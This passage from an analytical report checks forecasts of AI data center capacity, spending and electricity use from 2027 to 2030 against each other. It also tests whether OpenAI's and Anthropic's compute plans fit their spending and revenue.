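In August, Elon Musk posted that about 15 GW of the AI computing equipment produced in 2027 would not be switched on that year, and blamed the work of building transformers, wiring, chillers and networks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026). He called this a consensus estimate but named no source. If he meant facility power, the backlog would be 11.5 GW of IT power, barely more than a one-quarter delay would leave. If he meant IT power, it would be close to the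 backlog left if only 25 GW opened. His estimate can't settle the dispute until we know which he meant.

### Paying for it

Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power includes $13 billion for the building and its power supply. These amounts are equivalent to about $49 billion and $16 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

| What the money buys | 50 GW | 25 GW |
|---|---|---|
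| Full of AI equipment, GW of facility power | $2.1 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| Full of AI equipment, GW of IT power | $2.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Buildings and power only, GW of facility power | $0.7 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| Buildings and power only, GW of IT power | $0.8 trillion | $0.4 trillion |

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five hyperscalers will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025 and, for the first time, more than their combined operating cash flow. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $800 billion pays for about 20 GW, a little less than the 23 GW that the chips sold in 2026 need.

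The companies have so far described their 2027 spending only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly", according to Fitzgerald's quarterly spending tally, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies he tracks, which exclude Oracle, plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and he thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Older Wall Street estimates were above $850 billion, according to Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*.

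An anonymous analyst known as Mr. P expects $1.1–1.2 trillion, according to 叶 in *网红芯片分析师”P Equity访谈*. He also thinks memory could take 50–60% of it, which doesn't fit the cost of an AI data center. Memory and storage are about a third of Bernstein's price for a Rubin rack and about a quarter of the cost of the whole site.

A budget of $1.0 to 1.2 trillion is enough to fill 24 to 29 GW of facility power with AI equipment, so Gerstner's 25 GW is about what the hyperscalers could equip on their own. Anything more needs other buyers, and they also plan to spend heavily. SpaceX aims to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027 and possibly more than 10. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) put the cost at $300–500 billion, at $50 billion per gigawatt. They expect Microsoft to be SpaceX's largest customer, but Microsoft would rent the capacity, so the spending isn't counted twice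 in capex.

Together, the hyperscalers and SpaceX would spend $1.3 to 1.7 trillion, well short of the $2.5 trillion needed to fill 50 GW of IT power. If only 30 GW got AI equipment, the total cost would be about $1.8 trillion, with $0.8 trillion for all the buildings and $1.0 trillion for the equipment. Neoclouds, Oracle, developers and Chinese companies would have to supply the remaining $0.1 to 0.5 trillion. SemiAnalysis projects that annual AI capex will rise well past $2 trillion in 2028, which also suggests that it doesn't expect buyers to equip all 50 GW in 2027.

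Some of each year's spending is for capacity that opens later. In an interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the big four's forecast spending of $600 billion for 2026 would rent close to 50 GW for a year, far more than they would add, so part of it had to be for later capacity. Builders have already paid for part of the buildings that open in 2027, but in 2027 they will also be paying for those that open in 2028, which will be the larger sum if construction keeps accelerating.

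The mix of spending is another check. If companies built 50 GW of data centers but equipped only 30 GW, about 44% of their spending would go to buildings and power. Google put 35% of its technical infrastructure spending into data centers in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 32% for Van Nieuwerburgh's fully equipped campus. Google's share leaves out some building costs because landlords pay them for leased data centers, but its spending doesn't suggest that it expects many empty halls.

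### Falling shares and dearer loans

AI companies' shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). On the October panel, Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon took the weakness so far as a sign that investors doubted how long the buildout could last. He thought financing might be the buildout's most important constraint, but expected the industry to keep going for at least another year or two.

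The fall matters more now that the hyperscalers have little spare cash. Over the past twelve months, Fitzgerald's four companies had free cash flow, the cash left after capex, of $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. They spent at least about $630 billion on capex in that time, so their operating cash flow was roughly $700 billion. To spend $1.0 to 1.2 trillion on capex, they would have to raise $300 to 500 billion elsewhere, less any growth in operating cash flow. If they raised it by selling shares, a 25% drop in share price would mean issuing a third more shares to raise the same amount. Amazon's management told investors that "we can fund this plan", and its chief executive says its cloud capacity for 2027 is largely sold out, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*.

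Smaller builders are in a weaker position, and Patel estimates that companies other than the hyperscalers account for nearly half of construction demand. He said lenders now want yields of 13–15% even when Anthropic or OpenAI has promised to use the capacity, and that companies without such a customer struggle to borrow at all. His example was a bond that pays 12% interest and sold at 95% of face value, for a cluster that Anthropic will use. Its yield is 15% if the borrower repays in two years and 13.4% if it repays in five.

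A project that has a customer can bear the higher rate, and being refused a loan is the larger danger. Raising the cost of capital from 8% to 15% increases the annual cost of servers with a five-year life by about 19%, and Rasgon cited estimates that short-term rentals can bring in around $50 billion per gigawatt.

Tighter credit would probably reduce the number of running chips before it reduced the number of finished buildings. Most of the 24 GW at the 40 campuses is already more than half built. IT equipment makes up two-thirds of a site's cost, and buyers pay for much of it near the end of the project. A neocloud that loses its financing in mid-2027 could be left with a completed hall and no servers. SemiAnalysis could then be right about the 50 GW of buildings, while the AI equipment running in them came closer to Gerstner's 25 GW.

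## Do the forecasts for 2030 and beyond agree with one another?

Three forecasts of US data center capacity in 2030 agree to within about 20%, but global forecasts differ widely. The IEA expects about $4 trillion of data center spending in total by 2030, while Nvidia expects companies to spend $3–4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by then.

### Nine forecasts on one basis

For the United States, Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 GW by 2032. He puts investment from 2025 to 2032 at $10.3 trillion, including early spending on another 118 GW that will open later. McKinsey expects data centers to add about 120 GW of power demand by 2030. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, forecast in late 2025 that US data center demand would reach 106 GW in 2035.

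The IEA's latest projection of global data centre energy demand in 2030 is about 1,000 TWh, according to Davies (2026), in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, and Gartner's is 1,200 TWh. *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the property company JLL expects data centre capacity to grow from 103 to 200 GW by 2030. The market research firm IDC expects AI infrastructure spending of $1 trillion a year by 2029. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview of August 25, 2026 included a figure of 100 GW a year.

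The table converts all of these to facility power, dollars and electricity using three rates. A gigawatt of facility power costs $40 billion when filled with AI equipment, the central value for Nvidia's Rubin generation. A gigawatt of IT power needs 1.3 GW of facility power. A data center uses half of its rated facility power on average, or 4.4 TWh a year per gigawatt. Half is close to the 49% in Gartner's figures for all data centers, and to the 53% that a 60% load factor for AI servers implies once cooling is included. Published figures are in italics.

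| Forecast | Area and period | GW added | GW per year | Total cost | Cost per year | TWh per year used by the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | US, 2025–2032 | *183* | 23 | *$10.3 trillion*, with later projects | $1.3 trillion | 800 |
| McKinsey | US, 2026–2030 | *120* | 24 | $4.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 530 |
| BloombergNEF | US, 2026–2035 | 56 | 6 | $2.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | 250 |
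| IEA | World, 2026–2030 | *120* | 24 | *$4 trillion* | $0.8 trillion | 515 |
| Gartner | World, 2026–2030 | 172 | 34 | $6.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 750 |
| JLL | World, 2026–2030 | *97* | 19 | $3.9 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 420 |
| IDC | World, 2029 | | 36 | | *$1 trillion*, hardware only | 160 |
| Nvidia | World, 2030 | | 75–100 | | *$3–4 trillion* | 330–440 |
| Patel interview | World, no fixed year | | *100* | | $4.0 trillion | 440 |

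The BloombergNEF row subtracts the 50 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh gave in March as the installed US base. The IDC row divides by $28 billion per gigawatt, Van Nieuwerburgh's cost for IT equipment alone, because IDC's category covers servers and storage but not buildings. Converted costs are somewhat high for forecasts that include ordinary data centers, because those hold cheaper equipment.

### The American forecasts

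Van Nieuwerburgh's totals depend on when developers pay. At his $41 billion per gigawatt, 183 GW costs $7.5 trillion, which leaves $2.8 trillion of the $10.3 trillion for the 118 GW that opens after 2032. Those later projects would cost $4.8 trillion, so developers would have to pay 58% of their cost before 2033. That share is high because buyers pay for much of the IT equipment near the end of a project, and buildings and power supply for all 118 GW come to only $1.5 trillion.

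His total also seems to count each site's servers only once. If servers last five years, those installed from 2025 to 2027 would need replacing by 2032. At an even pace of 23 GW a year, that is 69 GW of servers, and replacing them would take $1.9 trillion of new IT equipment. The $10.3 trillion could still be about right if less of it goes to unfinished projects and more to replacements.

His share of GDP is consistent with his dollar total. Spending $10.3 trillion over eight years is $1.29 trillion a year, which is 3.63% of GDP, as he says, if GDP averages $35.5 trillion. US GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, and growth of 4% a year would bring the average to $35.7 trillion. In his March draft, he assumed 5% growth and estimated the share at 2.8% for an $8.2 trillion buildout, compared with 2.4% for railroad investment between 1865 and 1890.

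He is less careful when he compares electricity use. He writes that the buildout would double the consumption of the US residential sector, and that a 200 MW campus running continuously uses as much as 170,000 households. At that rate, 183 GW would match the use of 156 million households, more than the country has. The comparison therefore holds for the 183 GW only if every campus runs at full power all year. At half of rated power, the new sites would use about as much as 78 million households.

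McKinsey's most widely quoted number is that the US power sector could add more than 150 GW of capacity by 2030, even in a low-demand scenario. Its central projection is only 120 GW of new demand, but the 150 GW makes sense as power plants. By McKinsey's count, the country has about 40 GW of spare generating capacity and 100 GW of committed new plants, and will lose 50–75 GW to retirements. Against 120 GW of new demand, that leaves a shortfall of 30–55 GW. Adding the shortfall to the committed plants gives 130–155 GW of new generating capacity. Multiplying 150 GW by the cost per gigawatt of a data center would overstate McKinsey's forecast by a quarter.

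On a common basis, the American forecasts for 2030 are close:

- McKinsey's 121 GW of IT power is about 173 GW of facility power at its own conversion rate, and would use about 760 TWh.
- Van Nieuwerburgh's installed base of 50 GW, plus five years at 23 GW, comes to 165 GW and 720 TWh.
- The Berkeley Lab study by Smith and colleagues has 148 GW of grid connections and 649 TWh.

The largest gap ratio among the three forecasts is 1.17. They agree partly because of shared evidence. McKinsey relies on announced projects and grid queues, and Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft also based its capacity figures on announced and planned projects. Berkeley Lab started from server shipments, so its agreement with the other two is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other.

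BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 is far lower. If its 106 GW is capacity, the United States could pass it in 2027, because SemiAnalysis expects 91 GW of IT power, or 118 GW of facility power, by the end of that year. Goldman Sachs's 95 GW for the same date is nearly as high. McKinsey expects IT demand to grow sevenfold by 2035. Its growth rate implies 37 GW in 2025, and sevenfold growth from there gives 259 GW of IT power and about 370 GW of facility power, 3.5 times BloombergNEF's figure. If the sevenfold growth starts from 2024, facility power reaches about 290 GW, 2.7 times BloombergNEF's figure.

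The gap narrows if BloombergNEF's 106 GW is an average draw. Sites that use half their rated power would then need 212 GW of capacity, and the ratio between BloombergNEF's forecast and McKinsey's would be 1.4 to 1.7. Forecasts for 2035 should also have wider margins of error than those for 2030. McKinsey considers demand fairly certain only to 2030 and expects growth to slow afterwards, as operators replace old chips with more efficient ones instead of building new sites.

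### The world's electricity

The IEA's projection is a scenario rather than a prediction. It comes from the Stated Policies Scenario in *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. Carbon Brief's *IEA* (2026) explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will meet their pledges. A separate Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force.

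The outlook's data center figures fit together well. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, reports 120 GW of new capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI servers. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, gives $4 trillion of spending, or $33 billion per gigawatt. Electricity consumption rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 1,000 TWh. The increase is 4.3 TWh per new gigawatt, a load factor of 49%, which matches Gartner's. If 90 GW of AI capacity costs $40 billion per gigawatt, $0.4 trillion is left for the other 30 GW, which covers the buildings and power but not many servers. If the 120 GW were IT power, the load factor would fall to 38% and the cost to $26 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the 120 GW probably refers to facility power.

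The IEA's projection implies that chip sales stop growing in 2026. Chips sold that year need about 23 GW of facility power. If sales stayed at that level through 2030, they would total 115 GW. Owners would by then have retired the roughly 30 GW of chips sold through 2025, so the fleet would grow by 85 GW, close to the IEA's 90 GW or more of AI capacity.

Nvidia's and Broadcom's plans for 2027 imply chips for 40 to 48 GW of facility power. If sales held at that level until 2030, the fleet would grow by about 153 to 185 GW after retirements, 1.7 to 2.1 times the IEA's figure. The chip counts are uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, which is too little to explain the gap. The IEA's projection can be right only if Nvidia misses its forecast, sales fall after 2027, or a large share of the chips never gets power.

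The IEA's own explanation is the shortage of power connections. In its earlier 2026 projection, near-term bottlenecks held back growth until 2030, with faster growth possible afterwards. O'Sullivan reports that a data center takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation roughly twice as long. Operators can avoid part of that wait by using on-site power. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of power industry leaders, 65% of respondents expected to use it, mostly to get started sooner and to keep running without interruption. Grid delays are a good reason to doubt that every chip will be running by 2030, but they don't show that companies will install fewer chips in 2028 than in 2027.

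The IEA's projection for 2030 has also risen only about 6%, from 945 TWh in early 2025 to 950 TWh earlier in 2026 and about 1,000 TWh now. Nvidia's data center revenue, meanwhile, is expected to more than triple from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2027. The IEA may have included some of that growth from the start, but its projection would probably have risen more if its model responded to chip sales.

The IEA used satellite data to identify 93 large "AI factories" under construction that will need around 50 GW in total, or an average of 540 MW each. The 50 GW is 42% of all the capacity it expects by 2030. If builders finish in two or three years, nearly all of these sites will open by 2029. The remaining 70 GW has to cover smaller projects, ordinary data centers and everything that starts construction from now on.

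Gartner's 1,200 TWh fits chip sales better. Gartner forecast that consumption would rise 26% in 2026, to 565 TWh, and growth of 21% a year after that would bring it to 1,200 TWh in 2030. If three-quarters of the implied 172 GW of new capacity is for AI, as in the IEA's scenario, the AI fleet grows by 129 GW. Chip sales that stayed flat at the 2027 level would add 1.2 to 1.4 times as much, which is within the uncertainty. Gartner and the IEA differ by only 20% in their totals for 2030, but Gartner has 46% more growth from 2025, and growth determines how many chips and buildings the world needs.

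If the US forecasts are right, the IEA's world total allows little growth in other countries. The three estimates above put US data center consumption at 650 to 760 TWh in 2030, which leaves 240 to 350 TWh for the rest of the world. Other countries used about 250 TWh in 2025, if US consumption was the 234 TWh that Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies. Their consumption would therefore rise by at most 100 TWh in five years, and possibly not at all. Gartner's total leaves them 440 to 550 TWh, which is much more plausible given the pace of construction in China.

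JLL's forecast has the same problem. JLL expects the world to add 97 GW, less than McKinsey expects the United States alone to add. If JLL counts IT power, the comparable McKinsey figure for the United States is 84 GW, only 13 GW less than JLL's figure for the world. SemiAnalysis expects 161 GW of IT power worldwide at the end of 2027, which would leave only 39 GW to add over the next three years to reach JLL's 200 GW.

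### One trillion dollars a year, or four

Nvidia's forecast of $3–4 trillion in AI infrastructure spending by the end of the decade is an annual figure. Many readers took it to be a running total when the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, gave it in August 2025, but in November 2025 she called it annual spending.

A running total would also be too low. The five largest hyperscalers spent more than $400 billion on capex in 2025, will spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and are likely to spend $1.0–1.2 trillion in 2027. If their spending then stayed flat, their total since the start of 2025 would pass $3 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029, without counting any other buyer.

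At Nvidia's own cost of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, $3–4 trillion a year pays for 50 to 80 GW a year. That cost fits a gigawatt of IT power better than one of facility power, so the equivalent in facility power is about 65 to 104 GW a year. The 100 GW a year from the Patel interview is near the top of this range and would cost $4 trillion at $40 billion per gigawatt. It is compatible with the $3–4 trillion if it refers to facility power added worldwide around 2030.

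Reaching that level would take slower growth than the industry has had recently. Facility power for the chips sold each year would have to grow by 30–46% a year, from 23 GW in 2026 to between 65 and 104 GW in 2030, and it has been growing by about 80% a year. Chip factories are the main obstacle, since TSMC's N3 process can support only about 30 GW of IT power in 2027. Meeting Nvidia's figure would take about twice that output by 2030, from new factories and newer processes.

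If hyperscalers' spending grew at a constant rate from $0.8 trillion in 2026 to Nvidia's projected $3–4 trillion in 2030, the five-year total would be $8.6–10.5 trillion, or 2.2 to 2.6 times the IEA's $4 trillion. The two forecasts disagree, because both cover the world over the same years and uncertainty about costs can't explain so large a gap. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's path would add 215–260 GW and bring data centers' electricity consumption to 1,400–1,600 TWh, if none of the money went to replacing old equipment.

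Spending $4 trillion over five years would require a cut in annual spending. After 2026 and 2027, $2.0 to 2.2 trillion would remain for the next three years, or about $0.7 trillion a year. That is less than the hyperscalers alone are spending now, although some of their capex goes to things other than data centers. Tunguz's *The 4 trillion dollar AI data center debt wave* cites a figure of $5 trillion through 2030 from several asset managers, which is close to what the hyperscalers would spend if capex stayed at its 2027 level.

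IDC's forecast of $1 trillion for 2029 also looks low. Nvidia expects about $690 billion of data center revenue in fiscal 2028, and Broadcom's forecasts imply about $134 billion of AI revenue in calendar 2027. Chips, memory and networking made up 77% of Bernstein's price for a GB200 rack, so their combined $824 billion implies at least $1.07 trillion of spending on racks in 2027, slightly more than IDC's total for 2029. Part of the difference could be networking equipment that IDC counts elsewhere, but its forecast still requires spending to stop growing between 2027 and 2029.

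Several older forecasts now look too low. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* modeled generative AI spending on past technology booms, and its most aggressive scenario reached a total of $2.35 trillion by 2030. The hyperscalers will have spent about that much by the end of 2027, though not all of it on generative AI. Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers' computing needs would take $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. Subtracting their spending through 2027 leaves $0.5 to 0.7 trillion for 2028, less than they are spending in 2026.

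The CSIS scenario was at least internally consistent. It paired the $2.35 trillion with 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP of computing, the amount 112 million H100e would perform in a year at peak 8-bit speed. A Rubin site costs $19,000–22,000 per H100e, so $2.35 trillion would pay for 107 to 124 million H100e.

### Can revenue pay for it?

Gartner thinks the spending will not pay off by 2030. In October 2026 it estimated that owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and expected returns. It expects AI revenue attributable to data centers to reach at most $3.6 trillion. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, reports that Gartner expects the pressure to force more than 80% of neoclouds out of independent business. Hyperscalers are large enough to absorb the losses.

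Gartner's revenue forecast already allows for very fast growth. Tunguz, a venture investor, calculates that AI revenue would have to grow by 55% a year to rise from about $150 billion to $1.35 trillion in five years. At that rate, revenue from 2026 through 2030 would total $3.4 trillion if the $150 billion is for 2025, or $2.2 trillion if it is for 2026. Gartner's ceiling of $3.6 trillion is higher than both.

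The cost half depends on the cutoff date. A server bought in 2030 will earn money until about 2035, and a building for longer. If the $8.5 trillion includes the full cost of everything bought by 2030, comparing it with revenue through 2030 makes the shortfall look larger than it is. Epoch AI's capital recovery factors, 0.24 a year for servers and 0.13 for buildings, allow a rough correction. Suppose that two-thirds of each dollar buys IT equipment that lasts five years and the rest buys buildings that last 15:

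revenue needed over the whole life = ⅔ × 0.24 × 5 + ⅓ × 0.13 × 15 = $1.45 per dollar spent

If owners spread their purchases evenly over 2026–2030, the average asset will have been in use for 2.5 years at the end of 2030:

revenue needed by the end of 2030 = 2.5 × (⅔ × 0.24 + ⅓ × 0.13) = $0.51 per dollar spent

Only 35% of the lifetime amount is therefore due by the end of 2030. Of Gartner's $8.5 trillion, that is $3.0 trillion, less than the $3.6 trillion of revenue. If chips last only three years, the share rises to 46% and the amount due to $3.9 trillion, slightly more than the revenue. So Gartner's figures show that owners will depend on revenue continuing to grow after 2030 and on chips lasting at least about four years, but not that the buildout loses money.

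Bain, the consultancy, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. According to Cooter, Bain thinks companies could be spending $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2031, and that AI services would then have to bring in more than $6 trillion a year to cover the cost. The data centers themselves would cost much less than that. After several years of spending at $1.5 trillion, the annual capital cost would be about $1.2 trillion for servers and $0.4 trillion for buildings, and running costs would bring the total to roughly $1.8 trillion. Bain's figure therefore implies that AI companies would spend about 30% of their revenue on data centers, with the rest going to staff, sales, other costs and profit. Companies that spent a larger share on computing would need less revenue.

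People who expect revenue to follow point to current growth. Amazon's cloud business is growing by 37% a year, Microsoft's Azure by 43% and Google Cloud by 82%, and Tunguz notes that growth is accelerating. Amazon and Azure are below the 55% a year he calculates. McKinsey argues that overbuilding is unlikely because owners increasingly have contracts for their capacity, and large companies with strong cash flow do most of the investing. McKinsey's survey evidence is weaker. About a third of companies said they were scaling AI and 39% reported a measurable effect on profit, but 71% reported negative outcomes from putting it into use.

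Rental prices are the strongest evidence on this side, since short-term rentals can bring in around $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Those prices can't last through a buildout of this size. Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW is about 152 GW of IT power, which would earn $7.6 trillion a year at that rate, a quarter of US GDP. But at an annual cost of $8.5 to 11.7 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the sites need only $1.3 to 1.8 trillion a year, so rents could fall by three-quarters and still cover the costs. The low end, $1.3 trillion, is close to Tunguz's $1.35 trillion.

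The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* estimates that builders have about $7.5 trillion in available cash and borrowing. That would cover the $6.6 trillion cost based on Jensen Huang's lower estimate, but not the $8.6 to 10.5 trillion needed to reach Nvidia's annual spending figure. To close that gap, lenders and shareholders would have to provide at least another $1 trillion, or AI revenue would have to arrive early enough to pay for part of the construction.

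### A verdict on each forecast

| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh: 183 GW in the US by 2032 | Holds | Within 1.2× of McKinsey and Berkeley Lab at 2030 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh: $10.3 trillion | Holds on one reading | Requires paying 58% of the cost of later projects before 2033, or including replacement servers |
| McKinsey: more than 150 GW by 2030 | Holds on one reading | Only as new generating capacity; new data center demand is 120 GW |
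| BloombergNEF: 106 GW in the US by 2035 | Fails as capacity | Holds only if 106 GW is an average draw and McKinsey's sevenfold growth starts from 2024 |
| IEA: 1,000 TWh in 2030 | Consistent with itself, fails against chip plans | Chip sales would have to stop growing in 2026 or fall after 2027 |
| Gartner: 1,200 TWh in 2030 | Holds | Within 1.4× of flat chip sales after 2027 |
| JLL: 200 GW worldwide in 2030 | Fails as facility power | As IT power, it leaves almost no growth outside the US |
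| IDC: $1 trillion a year by 2029 | Fails | Supplier forecasts imply more than that in 2027 |
| Nvidia: $3–4 trillion | Holds on one reading | Annual spending in 2030, if chip factories double their 2027 output and funding grows |
| Patel interview: 100 GW a year | Holds on one reading | As world additions of facility power, it matches the top of Nvidia's range |
| Gartner: $8.5 trillion needed, $3.6 trillion of revenue | Holds on one reading | The shortfall is large only if owners must recover the whole cost by 2030 |

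## Do the AI companies' own compute plans add up?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans are broadly consistent with what each company pays for computing today. But many of the reported totals are not comparable, because they cover different periods or count the same capacity twice.

Both companies rent nearly all their computing, so the best measure for them is annual rent per gigawatt of IT power. The owner would lose money if the rent were far below its annual cost per gigawatt, which is $8.5 billion for GB200s and $11.7 billion for Rubins.

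### OpenAI's fleet, measured twice

OpenAI has disclosed that its computing used 1.9 GW of power when 2025 ended, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW the year before that. Epoch AI adjusts the 2025 figure to 1.95 GW to allow for rounding, reporting errors and a small chance that the figure refers to facility power. It assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier.

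That gives OpenAI 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU, plus some older A100s. One Blackwell and 1.48 Hoppers need 4,240 watts of IT power and provide 4.01 H100e, which is 945,000 H100e per gigawatt. At that rate, 1.95 GW would provide 1.84 million H100e. Epoch's estimate is 1.74 million, and the less efficient A100s probably explain most of the difference.

Epoch's second estimate starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily by a factor of g, then

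spending rate at year end = year's spending × g × ln g ÷ (g − 1)

With g = 2.4, OpenAI was spending at a rate of $24.5 billion a year at the end of 2025. With Epoch's result of 1.64 million H100e, that works out to $1.70 per H100e-hour, a little below the $1.95 Epoch uses for Anthropic in 2024.

The 90% ranges are 1.25 to 2.19 million for the power estimate and 1.14 to 2.41 million for the spending estimate. The two estimates differ by a factor of only 1.06, although the same methods differ by a factor of 1.3 for the end of 2024.

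The spending estimate also helps show whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW refers to IT power or facility power. If it were facility power, the fleet would have only a little over 1 million H100e, at or below the bottom of the spending-based range. So OpenAI almost certainly meant IT power. Neither estimate is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which could add about 25%.

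### Why did Anthropic spend so little?

Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's power. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending for the year at $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's. The first percentage is 1.8 times the second.

Anthropic's IPO filings narrow the gap slightly. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. That is 45% of OpenAI's spending, which lowers the ratio to 1.6.

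**Late growth.** A company that adds most of its capacity late in the year ends the year with a large fleet but a small annual compute bill. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its spending in the second half of 2025 works out to $5.0 billion, about twice the first half's. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first.

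Anthropic was thus spending at an annual rate of $10 billion in late 2025 and $13 billion in early 2026, or about $12 billion at the turn of the year. That is 49% of OpenAI's rate at the time, so late growth lowers the gap ratio only to 1.5.

**Cheaper chips.** About half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and it rented Google's TPUs too. According to the estimate based on Bernstein's figures, a site with custom chips costs roughly 16% less to build and equip than one with Nvidia's. If rents are proportionally lower, the gap ratio falls to between 1.3 and 1.4, depending on how much of the fleet uses custom chips.

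OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so any bias in its memo probably understates Anthropic's capacity, which would make the gap wider. Spending alone could explain the ratio only if Anthropic had just 0.93 GW. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, which need 0.61 GW. A second Amazon campus, in Mississippi, probably served Anthropic too and would bring the total to 0.87 GW. That would leave only 0.06 GW for the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rented.

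The memo's figure is therefore unlikely to be far too high. Epoch estimates Anthropic's power at 1.0 to 1.9 GW, or about 1.4× in either direction, so the remaining gap is within the uncertainty.

### OpenAI's 30 gigawatts

In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments for about 30 GW, costing about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt of IT power.

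OpenAI's later totals are smaller because they stop at 2030. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July it reportedly raised the figure to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation from the same month put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion, which may cover more than the other figures (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The capacity target has stayed at 30 GW, which OpenAI repeated to investors in April (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

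The $750 billion is mostly rent, and OpenAI will pay a full year's rent on 30 GW only after all of that capacity is running. The total has to cover the gigawatt-years from 2026 through 2030, which equal the average fleet (by the same formula as for the chips' electricity use) multiplied by the number of years. Dividing $750 billion by 30 GW ignores this and gives $25 billion per gigawatt, which looks far too low.

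To grow from 1.9 to 30 GW in five years, OpenAI would have to multiply its capacity by 1.74 each year, much less than the tripling it managed in both 2024 and 2025. On that path, it would use 51 gigawatt-years over the five years.

OpenAI expects to grow faster than that at first. Its internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, for which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses 12 GW as an example. Outside forecasters expect it to have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. If OpenAI has 5.5 GW then and 12 GW in 2027, and grows only 1.36 times a year after that, its compute use adds up to 71 gigawatt-years by the end of 2030.

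| OpenAI's spending, 2026–2030 | Rent per GW-year, steady growth | Rent per GW-year, fast start |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion (February) | $11.8 billion | $8.5 billion |
| $750 billion (July) | $14.7 billion | $10.6 billion |
| $856 billion (July presentation) | $16.8 billion | $12.1 billion |

OpenAI paid about $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year in 2025, when its fleet averaged 1.1 GW. Its 2026 budget is about $50 billion, or $14.8 billion per gigawatt-year if it ends the year with 5.5 GW. The two later totals imply rents close to current ones if OpenAI grows steadily. On the faster path, rents would have to fall by about 20–30% after 2026, to roughly what a gigawatt of Rubins costs its owner. The February total would leave the companies renting compute to OpenAI no profit on the faster path, so it holds only if most of the capacity arrives late.

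The 2030 totals also show that $1.4 trillion is now too low for eight years of rent. If OpenAI spends $856 billion through 2030, $544 billion is left for the next three years, or $6 billion for each of their 90 gigawatt-years. That is less than any estimate of what a gigawatt-year costs the owner. At $10–12 billion per gigawatt-year, the eight-year total would be $1.8–1.9 trillion.

OpenAI's plan to spend $856 billion on computing looks tight but possible if its revenue grows as projected. The July presentation projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026, and negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the five years. Reaching that revenue would require growth averaging 77% a year for four years. At a steady 77%, revenue would total about $760 billion. Adding the $278 billion gives $1,038 billion to spend, and subtracting the $856 billion for computing leaves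 $182 billion, about a quarter of revenue, for salaries, marketing and everything else. Stan points out that partners finance much of the construction, which would leave OpenAI with more cash.

### Counting the same gigawatt twice

OpenAI has deals with chip suppliers and separate deals for sites, and each gigawatt of capacity needs both. In autumn 2025 it announced deals for 10 GW of chips from Nvidia, 6 GW from AMD and 10 GW of custom accelerators from Broadcom. It later agreed to use 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips, which brings the total for chips to 28 GW.

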